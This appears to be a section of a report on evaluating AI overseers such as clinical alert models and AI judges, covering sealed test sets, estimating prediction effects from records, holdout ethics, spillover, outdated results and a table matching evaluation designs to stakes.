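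### Sealed test sets

A sealed test set contains cases with answers fixed in advance and hidden from the overseer's developers. The overseer can't change those answers, so its score doesn't depend on how anyone would have responded to its verdicts. But the answers aren't fully independent of the overseer if they record outcomes from a period when an earlier version was in use, because those outcomes already include that version's effects.

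A team should also fix every setting of an AI judge before opening the set. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention an audit of three commercial AI scribes in which the judge confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors under one instruction and 79.0% under another, with nothing else changed.

Rerunning the judge on the same labelled cases is a good way to detect changes in the judge itself, for example after its supplier updates the model. But it can't show whether the judge still works on current cases, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend also having clinicians review new ones.

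### Estimating the effect from existing records

A company that has used an overseer for years may not need a new experiment. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied when ordinary records are enough to estimate

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome Y for a case with features x if the overseer gives it the prediction ŷ. Anyone who knows this quantity can work out how a new model would affect outcomes before using it.

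Records from a single model usually aren't enough to separate a prediction's effect on the outcome from other causes. If a hospital's model gives every 80-year-old a risk of 70% and every 50-year-old a risk of 20%, you can't tell from the outcomes how much of the difference between the groups comes from age and how much from doctors' reactions to the scores. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the two effects can be separated.

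- **The predictions already contain randomness.** Some systems add random noise to protect privacy, for example. Similar people then receive different predictions, and comparing them works like a small trial.
- **The prediction follows a more complicated pattern than the outcome would on its own.** Suppose risk would rise in a straight line with age, but the model's score follows a curve. If actual outcomes also curve, the curve must come from people's reactions to the score. This works only if the straight line is a correct assumption and the score's effect simply adds to the effect of age.
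- **The prediction jumps at a threshold.** Suppose an alert goes off at a risk of 70%. Patients at 69% and 71% are nearly identical, but only the second group gets an alert. If 69% of those just below the threshold deteriorate and 55% of those just above it, the alert prevented about 15 deteriorations per 100 patients. The comparison applies only near the threshold, unless the alert has the same effect on everyone.

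The researchers tested these ideas on American census data with simulated reactions to predictions. When one of the three conditions held, a model that used the earlier prediction as an input could forecast outcomes under a new predictor. When none did, adding the earlier prediction made the forecasts worse, so adding it doesn't solve the problem by itself.

All three methods require a record of the prediction people saw, so a team should log every verdict from the first day. They also assume that a prediction affects only the person it concerns. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using the results for small changes to a model, since estimates become less reliable as the new predictions differ more from the old ones. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends using existing data to choose between models before paying for a randomised trial.

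### Withholding useful warnings

The main ethical objection to silent running, holdouts and randomised showing is that someone may be harmed because nobody saw a warning. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) notes that this complicates informed consent and equipoise, the uncertainty about which treatment is better that normally justifies a trial.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing a holdout also harms people, because the score then becomes less accurate for everyone as the population changes. In their model, the total harm from these errors grows at least in proportion to the population N if the team either never updates the score or retrains it on outcomes the score has influenced. With a holdout and suitably frequent updates, it grows only as N^(2/3). They accept that a holdout can't be used where it would be intolerable for even one person to go without a score, and consider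 it easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay.

The reply is most convincing when nobody has shown that the overseer helps. *Transforming sepsis management* cites evaluations finding that fewer than 10% of the AI medical devices approved in the United States had support from prospective clinical trials. Hiding an untested alert from half the doctors may protect patients from false alarms as well as deny them warnings. Once a trial has found a large benefit, withholding the alert needs a much stronger reason. A hospital could then show every alert above a very high score and randomise only the rest, but it would learn nothing new about the most urgent cases.

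### Spillover and users who learn the pattern

People who see verdicts on some cases may handle other cases differently. A doctor who has learned from visible alerts which patients tend to deteriorate may give better care to patients whose alerts are hidden, so the trial underestimates the alert's benefit. When time is short, nurses may instead spend more of it with patients who have visible alerts. Patients with hidden alerts then get less care than they would if no alert existed, and the trial overestimates the benefit.

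Randomising whole wards or teams reduces both effects, but the trial then needs more patients because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. With 50 patients per ward and 2% of the variation in outcomes lying between wards, it needs about twice as many as a trial that randomises individual patients (1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98). Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also suggest having some doctors treat only held-out patients. They add that if doctors permanently learn from the score, what they learned can count as part of ordinary care for the next version.

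Users may also work out which cases are in the holdout. A doctor who knows a patient has no score may take extra care, while one who doesn't know may be reassured by the lack of an alert. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest giving held-out patients a simple score based on expert opinion, without telling doctors which kind of score they are seeing. This works like a placebo, but it would be hard to justify if doctors trusted the simple score too much. For code changes and AI agents, a fresh random draw for each task is harder to guess than a fixed schedule.

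### Results that go stale

A silent run or trial tests one version of an overseer in one period. Fosset and colleagues give the example of sepsis, which international guidelines redefined in 2016. Models built for the old definition, which relied on signs of inflammation, performed erratically under the new one, which requires organ failure. A trial running at the time would have had to change its outcome measure halfway through.

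One proposal is to use adaptive platform trials, which can add a new version of a model as another arm and drop an old one without restarting. For minor updates, the example given is a seven-day silent run before the new version replaces the old one. A week is long enough to find broken inputs but too short to count deaths within 30 days.

In another of their examples, a sepsis model becomes unreliable for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital turns off the alerts for that group and retrains the model on data collected while they are off. The pause is a temporary holdout, but not a random one, so it can't show whether the alerts had been helping those patients.

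### Matching the design to the question and the stakes

The table assumes that the team logs every verdict, including those it hides.

| Question | If mistakes are minor and reversible | If mistakes are grave or rare |
|---|---|---|
| Is the overseer accurate enough to launch? | Silent running and a sealed test set | The same, with planted cases for the gravest failures |
| Are flagged cases really bad? | Random release of a small share | Sandbox runs, planted sound cases and blinded expert review |
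| What does the overseer miss? | Random review of unflagged cases | Planted faults and a larger random review |
| Do people do better when they see the verdicts? | Random showing, case by case | A trial that randomises wards or teams, with rules for stopping early |
| What data should train the next version? | A random holdout | A small holdout that excludes the most urgent cases, or records from before launch |
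| Has an update changed the overseer? | A fixed set of labelled cases and a short silent run | The same, with a longer silent run and expert review of fresh cases |
| What effect have past verdicts had? | Existing records, if verdicts varied at random or jumped at a threshold | The same, for small changes only, followed by a trial |
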